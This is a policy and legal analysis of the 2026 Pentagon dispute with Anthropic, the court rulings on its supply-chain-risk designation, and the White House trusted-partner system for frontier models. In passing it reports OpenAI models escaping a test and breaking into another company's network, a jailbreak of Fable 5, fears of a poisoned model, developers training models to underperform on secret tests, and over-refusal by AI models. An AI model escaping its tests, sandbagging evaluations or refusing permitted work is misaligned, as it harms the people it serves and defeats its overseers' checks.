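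Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon wrote its risk analysis on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.

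### What the two laws require

Hegseth used two laws at once. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier excluded under it has 60 days from the notice to challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

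| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What did Hegseth have to find? | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | He made the same two findings, and also found an urgent need to act at once |
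| Who gets notice? | Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The supplier, with a chance to respond |
| What did the designation bar? | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Contractors' use of Anthropic products in Pentagon work |

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic products from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

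Neither designation went as far as Hegseth's post. Under the post, a boot maker that sells to the army and uses Claude to write advertisements for hikers would have had to give up either Claude or its army sales. The formal designations would have let it keep both, because the advertisements are unrelated to its military work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the post's wider ban.

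### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's written analysis is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto" over the military. Commanders do need to know in advance what their software will do. Claude might, for example, help to run a missile-defence system that has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. Lawyers might disagree about whether that was autonomous warfare, and there would be no time to settle the question during an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

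There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses military AI but cannot remove Amodei. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

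The other half of Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might tamper with Claude by disabling it or changing its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Its stated reasons for distrust were Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 and an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation.

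These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The incidents show that Claude sometimes refuses a government customer's request and that people at Anthropic have views on military operations. The main legal question became whether that makes a company a supply-chain risk.

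### Anthropic's case

Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, which would violate the First Amendment. It also argued that the government had denied it due process, because the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Tests cannot cover every situation, so a secretly altered model could pass them, but that is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models.

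The company also argued that the Pentagon could more easily just stop buying Claude. The government replied that this would not stop Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, because a contractor can build Claude into a product that the Pentagon buys under another name. But Michael's memo didn't mention it, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred.

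### The rulings in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures while the case continued. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* presents the dispute as part of a public debate about whether the company or the Pentagon should decide what military AI can safely do. Lin did not settle that debate, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

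On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. On retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without those statements.

Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology as well as its contract terms. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". No document in the file had described the company as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

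Michael's emails were also awkward for the government. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If Michael had believed that in March, he would have had little reason to sign a new contract with the company.

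The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the first law and its own regulations require. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but did not discuss any he had considered.

On due process, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that gave Hesai, a Chinese sensor company, the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, and she saw no reason to give an American company less protection. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

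### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to the second designation, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In June the Pentagon reconsidered and reaffirmed the designation, as Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

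On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, a supplier can be a risk without bad intent.

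MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. He also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision satisfied due process.

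Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product does not pose that kind of threat. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

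### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws are worded differently enough that the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk even if each read its own statute correctly. One law concerns an "adversary" engaged in sabotage, which is unlikely to describe a company that announces what its product won't do. The other concerns "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which could describe almost any supplier.

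The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond protecting military systems and were the measures easiest to see as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower order limited to Pentagon work.

Lin and Katsas also describe the technology differently. Lin treated Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual, because the company could not enforce them on a model the Pentagon was already using. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce them through training. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic can't change an installed model but could train the next one to refuse certain tasks before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit relied on that possibility even though the government had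 abandoned its claim about installed models.

The courts also disagreed on points that had little to do with the statutes. Both owed the Pentagon deference on national security. Lin held that deference could not make up for the lack of a specific reason to expect sabotage, whereas the D.C. majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision on the risk as it defined it. Lin would not excuse the missing procedures, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind. The D.C. majority treated procedural failings as harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed the result. That reasoning is uncomfortable because it gives an official a better excuse for not listening first if he publicly announces that his decision is final.

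The rulings conflict most directly on retaliation. Anthropic refused the contract term and publicly explained its refusal at almost the same time, so the timing alone can't show which provoked Hegseth. Lin emphasised the hostile language and contradictory behaviour, while the D.C. majority emphasised the failed negotiation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority. That may have influenced how much they trusted the Pentagon, but nothing in the rulings proves it, and Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

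### Where contractors stand

The California ruling removed the first designation, Hegseth's wider order and most agencies' bans. The second designation remains in force, so contractors still can't use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises them to look for indirect uses too, and to be careful about what they certify. A contractor might not know, for example, that a subcontractor's programming assistant runs on Claude.

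The measures hurt Anthropic's business before any court ruled. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. These figures come from Anthropic, the plaintiff. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

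In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA represents technology companies and had backed Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow law. Its concern is still reasonable, since software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products.

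On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by then. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

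### Was the designation political?

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, after the company announced its restricted Mythos model, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that the Office of Management and Budget was setting up procedures for agencies to use the model, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if those reports are right, part of the department was adopting an Anthropic product about a month after the order to remove all of the company's products.

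Lin's injunction had stopped agencies from carrying out the president's ban, but it didn't require them to adopt Mythos. Their choice to do so is good evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage, because a tool for finding flaws in government software would give a saboteur an excellent opportunity to hide some. It is much weaker evidence against the reasoning the D.C. Circuit accepted. A restriction on autonomous weapons hardly matters to an agency looking for software flaws, so officials could sensibly want Mythos for that job and still keep Claude out of weapons.

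The Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude was probably not political. Hegseth had stated the "any lawful use" rule in January and applied it to every AI supplier, and a customer may reject a product whose terms it dislikes. The designation is harder to defend, because companies had no published warning that refusing the clause would make them a security risk, and because Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press against it in his memo. Given this and Michael's email about a nearly finished contract, Hegseth likely used the designation at least partly to punish Anthropic or gain leverage.

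Nobody knows whether the Pentagon would have designated a company that refused the same clause without publicity. A rival that had done so would provide a better test, but Hegseth told Anthropic that none of its competitors had raised the same concerns.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling would also make it harder to prove that a future designation was political. If the law covers any supplier that limits what its product does, a Secretary who wants to punish a critic can usually find a limit to cite. For example, a drone maker controls how its aircraft operate when it programs them to stay away from airports. The Secretary would still have to find that the limit endangered national security, but under this ruling the court would defer heavily to that judgement.

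## The US government's selection of trusted partners, June to December 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which one customer could use Claude. In June 2026 the Trump administration took up the broader question of who should get the most capable models first. President Trump signed an order for a voluntary selection system on 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models, and by the end of the month officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one by one.

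### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the system, in consultation with several White House offices and the Commerce Department. The text that the White House issued has three steps:

1. The government tests a model's cyber skills with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
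2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

A developer can decline to take part. The only guidance on choosing partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. A power company would qualify, but so could almost any large business that runs important software. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start and contains no procedure for removing a partner.

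Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). What was new was the government's say over who got access next. The research service, which advises Congress, also pointed out that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract hackers.

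Section 3(c) rules out using the section as authority to require licensing or preclearance of new models. But another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export-control law, which it soon did.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders. Here it means that a company refused as a partner can't sue officials for ignoring the order. The company could still bring a claim under another law or the Constitution, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but it would need a government decision to challenge. When officials and a developer choose partners together, officials can say that the developer made the choice.

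The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could offset some of the advantage that allow-lists give to well-known companies. But the order doesn't specify whether the department, the developer or the Treasury can approve a request from, for example, a county water utility that wants a covered model before its general release.

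### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Within hours, the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to an August letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

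Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. RUSI reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking for the controls to be lifted and for an open, scientific process for assessing such risks in future.

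On 26 June Commerce let a defined set of trusted partners, roughly 100 according to Quartz (2026), use Mythos 5 again. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own programme for selected defenders, had about 200 members by then, so Commerce apparently didn't readmit all of them, though no public account explains how the two lists overlapped. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, so the partners on its list had regained access four days before others. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic had to change.

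There are reasons to suspect that politics influenced the directive. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and RUSI thinks it was making a public example of the company. RUSI also mentions that Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat after he met technology executives at the G7 summit that month. His statement was about the company, but the directive was supposed to address a flaw in two models.

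Other evidence suggests that security was a real concern. Both models were new and unusually good at hacking, and officials restricted a comparable OpenAI model two weeks later, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI received a request before launch and Anthropic received an order after it. But even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is severely critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". The public evidence doesn't establish the motive, but it does show that a nationality rule was a clumsy way to deal with a jailbreak, since American and foreign criminals could use the same one.

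### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Gold also cites an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

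When OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June, it described the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording describes telling the government who the users are, which is weaker than asking its permission. Altman's memo to his staff is probably more accurate, because he had less reason to be diplomatic with them.

Reports differ slightly on the number of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) gives a total of about 20, each approved by the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had received access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. If Bloomberg's figure covers only Bedrock, the full list may have been longer, since OpenAI also sells access directly.

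OpenAI said it had agreed because it saw the preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that the company wanted to help design a repeatable process in the meantime and didn't believe such government control of access should become the long-term default. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to agree. Its main rival had lost two models overnight two weeks earlier, so a short preview must have seemed a small concession by comparison.

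The preview was fairly short. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Twelve days is much less than the 30 that the order allows for government review alone, but a company that sells access to its models still loses income and some of its lead over competitors in that time.

Neither June intervention used the executive order's system, which officials were still designing. Commerce issued the order to Anthropic and the White House made the request to OpenAI, although the executive order had put three other departments in charge. Gold found that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing policy.

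Allies had reason to be uneasy too. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the same time. When Combs asked about the contradiction, the State Department said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The two goals are compatible, but that wouldn't help a German hospital decide whether to build its systems around a model that Washington can switch off.

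### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC then reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were taking over the choice of who gets the newest models. One of them said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies, and that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. These approvals would have covered Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak.

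A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". After Commerce's directive in June, that statement is hard to accept as a description of practice, because officials can make clear which decision they want even when the company formally makes it.

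CNBC's account of what would happen next relied on very few anonymous sources, and later events only partly matched it. When Anthropic reorganised its cyber programme in October, all three tiers included Mythos 5.1, but it vetted applicants with the US government only for the highest. Officials may have approved that arrangement privately, but the public evidence suggests that Anthropic still chose most of its customers without asking the government about each one.

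The reported role also went beyond the order's description of the clearinghouse. Trump had told the Treasury to set up a body that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Choosing the users of new models was a separate task, under a different section. Combining the two has some logic, since a clearinghouse can see which companies fix flaws quickly and would therefore make good early users. But nobody has shown that Gold Eagle uses its records this way.

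### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, the deadline in the order, and previewed it to selected companies. In September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources connected to the order, that the review covers closed frontier models that could endanger national security but exempts open-source ones. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in secure environments that several officials could access, while AI companies' employees would have limited use of them. The tests and the framework would stay classified.

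The reported exemption is practical in one respect, because the government can ask OpenAI to wait but has no similar influence over a Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed about as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. A list of trusted partners does little to keep a capability from attackers who can get it from Moonshot.

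The exemption gives American developers an odd incentive to release the weights of dangerous models. A company that did so would avoid review, though it could never take the weights back, while a rival that kept its model on its own servers would face a delay. Most leading American companies make money by keeping their best models closed, so few would release one just to avoid a month's review. The exemption matters more for a company that was undecided or already planned an open release.

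A month also matters in this industry. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was roughly six months behind the United States in frontier AI, as Axios noted. A full 30-day review would use up about a sixth of that lead if the developer could do nothing else during it. In practice, the developer could keep testing safeguards or preparing customers, so the review should usually use up less of the lead.

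Stan names Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology as leaders of the coalition that asked for publication in September. Smaller open-source developers would need to read any exemption in the framework to know whether it covered them, though the administration could answer that they didn't need a preview if they were exempt. For instance, a developer might publish one version of a model and sell access to a stronger closed version, and it could learn only from the text how officials would treat the two.

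### Who is on the list?

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". As the headline suggests, companies were struggling to understand the programme. The public record had improved little by early December.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
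|---|---|---|
| Who are the partners? | Press estimates for June of about 100 for Mythos 5 and at least 20 for GPT-5.6 | An official list of members |
| By what criteria? | The order's general aims | A standard that a company could try to meet |
| Whom have officials refused? | No documented case | The number of applications and refusals |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days for the government's own access | The length of partners' early access, and any later review of their status |
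| With what appeal? | No enforceable right under the order | Any procedure for reconsidering a refusal |

The lack of documented refusals is very weak evidence that officials have refused nobody. A company that was refused but hopes to be selected later has good reason to keep quiet, and one that doesn't know whom to ask may never receive a formal refusal.

Drift is just as hard to assess. If officials chose partners again for each model, they would have a regular chance to notice changes, but the order would also let them reuse the same list.

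The five senators sent their August letter to six officials, including the secretaries of State, Treasury and Commerce and the White House chief of staff. One of their nine questions was which agencies and officials make the decisions, so people further from government, such as a hospital's IT manager, were unlikely to know.

### The September accord and the December meeting

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

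Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, they will announce a plan for technical controls, including on cyber and biological risks, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

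These commitments concern how companies control the models they develop, whereas the trusted-partner programme is for users. None of them gives a signatory early access to anyone's model. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services didn't sign the accord but had been Glasswing partners since April, so access to Anthropic's restricted models didn't depend on signing.

Officials could still treat the six signatories as an informal list of trusted developers. They might review a signatory's model faster because an auditor has already examined its controls. That would be a fair use of the accord if the audits were thorough and any developer could join on the same terms. The published milestones include no such benefit, and the companies had not yet agreed on how to audit the controls. At the December meeting, they committed to coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed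 the need for auditing standards.

Anthropic signed while the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation was still in force. As with the exports programme, this makes it harder for outsiders to infer what the administration means by "trusted".

### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system without a law authorising it. In its view, officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It calls the programme voluntary "in name only", because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June.

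This describes the GPT-5.6 release well. OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to sell it and waited until officials agreed. The argument is less certain for later models, since outsiders don't know what happens to a developer that turns down the August framework. The Center also calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the executive order. The directive went against the order's spirit, but section 3(c) limited only what officials could do under that section, and Commerce relied on export-control powers instead.

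RUSI is more concerned about the vagueness of the programme. A "trusted partner" might get the ordinary model or one with its safeguards removed, for a week or for a year. RUSI argues that the term can serve as a political designation in place of a technical one. It also worries about companies negotiating with the government one at a time. A developer that has just lost a government contract, for instance, would find it hard to refuse the next request. A published standard would give it some grounds to refuse.

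RUSI compares the American approach with the EU AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to request documents from developers and evaluate their models. The comparison is fair for the first part of the American system, in which the government tests a model. But those European powers don't show how a government should choose a company's customers, which is the part of the American system most open to favouritism.

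The senators mainly object to the uncertainty. They argue that if the US government can cut off a leading model without notice, customers will avoid depending on American models and may turn to Chinese ones. They note that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June directive. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers were switching.

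Their second example is better. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network, and the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests. This shows a drawback of strict safeguards more than of choosing partners. It may even support a larger trusted list, because a company officials had already approved could have used a more permissive American model on the day of the attack.

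Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, partly agrees with the senators. He told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, but that no other country is close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

### Feared abuses

The Center for American Progress describes three hypothetical cases of political influence. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, or that officials have accepted or refused any partner for political reasons.

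The election example would not fit well with the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure, although officials could point out that hackers do attack political parties. The public might well not find out about such a choice. Fotak and colleagues could measure the effect of donations on tariff exemptions because the applications were public. Nobody could repeat that study for trusted partners, because the government has published neither the applications nor the results. The programme's clean record so far is therefore weak evidence that partners have been chosen fairly.

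### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials have good reasons to keep the test secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and hackers might learn from the tasks which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Hiding the partners' names is also defensible, because an attacker seeking an unreleased model could look for the partner with the worst security. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos in April through an outside vendor. But Anthropic had published the names of eleven Glasswing partners that month, so at least some companies evidently consider the risk acceptable.

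The need for speed in an emergency can justify rough decisions. The July break-in came without warning, and the senators write that the government "cannot be passive" about such abilities. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the government may properly recall a dangerous model, but he called its handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". A month's head start could also do a great deal of good if it goes to organisations that run hospitals and power grids, and they use the time to repair their systems.

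These arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the selection criteria. Publishing a requirement that partners, for example, run critical infrastructure and keep their login systems secure would give honest companies a standard to work towards and be of little use to attackers. The emergency had also passed by August, when officials finished the framework. They had already shown it to some of the companies it would affect, so continued secrecy mostly disadvantaged the companies that hadn't seen it.

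## Safeguards proposed for trusted lists, and what each would fix

The White House has not published the framework it finished in August 2026, so most companies don't know what protection it gives them against a mistaken or political decision. Two bills that House members introduced in July would put some safeguards into law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes others for the trusted-partner programme, and cloud computing and European AI law provide working models. No safeguard fixes all of wrongful inclusion, wrongful exclusion, drift and political designation, and most safeguards slow decisions down.

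### What Congress is considering

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed outside assessors and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident.

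| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Security agencies, after an outside assessment |
| What triggers action? | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A model that passes the classified cyber threshold |
| How long can a restriction last? | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed limit | No change to the executive order |
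| Who assesses? | Licensed organisations that developers hire | The department, after an order | Federally funded research centres |
| Criteria for trusted partners? | None | None | NIST would publish them |

Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, released a summary of a new version of the bill on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, but the new one would let stronger state laws stand. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the details below come from the July version.

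Democrats will control the next Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). President Trump could still veto a bill, and he has encouraged the AI industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in AI legislation in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

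### Published criteria, with a classified annex

If a list-keeper publishes its criteria, companies know what they need to do to qualify, and a refused company can argue that it already does. This mainly reduces wrongful exclusion. It also makes favouritism riskier, because outsiders can ask why one qualified company is on the list and another isn't.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, and write criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. For example, a company might qualify if hospitals or power grids depend on its systems, and a small firm could meet that criterion as well as a large one.

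Some reasons for a decision will have to stay secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would report its emergency orders to Congress in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if needed. A list-keeper could explain admissions and refusals the same way. For example, it might publish that a cloud company failed the staff-vetting requirement and put the intelligence about a particular employee in a classified annex.

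The EU AI Act shows how a law can make a government's powers public without publishing its tests. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate an EU-wide risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the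 fine in the EU's courts.

A developer can therefore learn from the law what officials may demand and what happens if it refuses. Most American developers can't find out either of these things because of the August framework's secrecy. But the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so they have little track record. They also apply to developers, and would not stop a government from favouring particular customers.

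Publishing criteria need not help attackers much, as long as the list-keeper withholds the partners' names and the weaknesses inspectors found. A bigger problem is that officials can publish criteria too vague to restrain their choices, as the Commerce Department did with its list of approved chip recipients in the United Arab Emirates.

### Notice, a hearing and a judge

Advance notice lets a company correct a factual mistake before it loses customers. An appeal lets it do so afterwards, and judicial review puts the decision before a judge who doesn't work for the official who made it. These safeguards mostly address wrongful exclusion, but they can also expose a political designation if its stated evidence is poor, as Xiaomi's lawsuit did.

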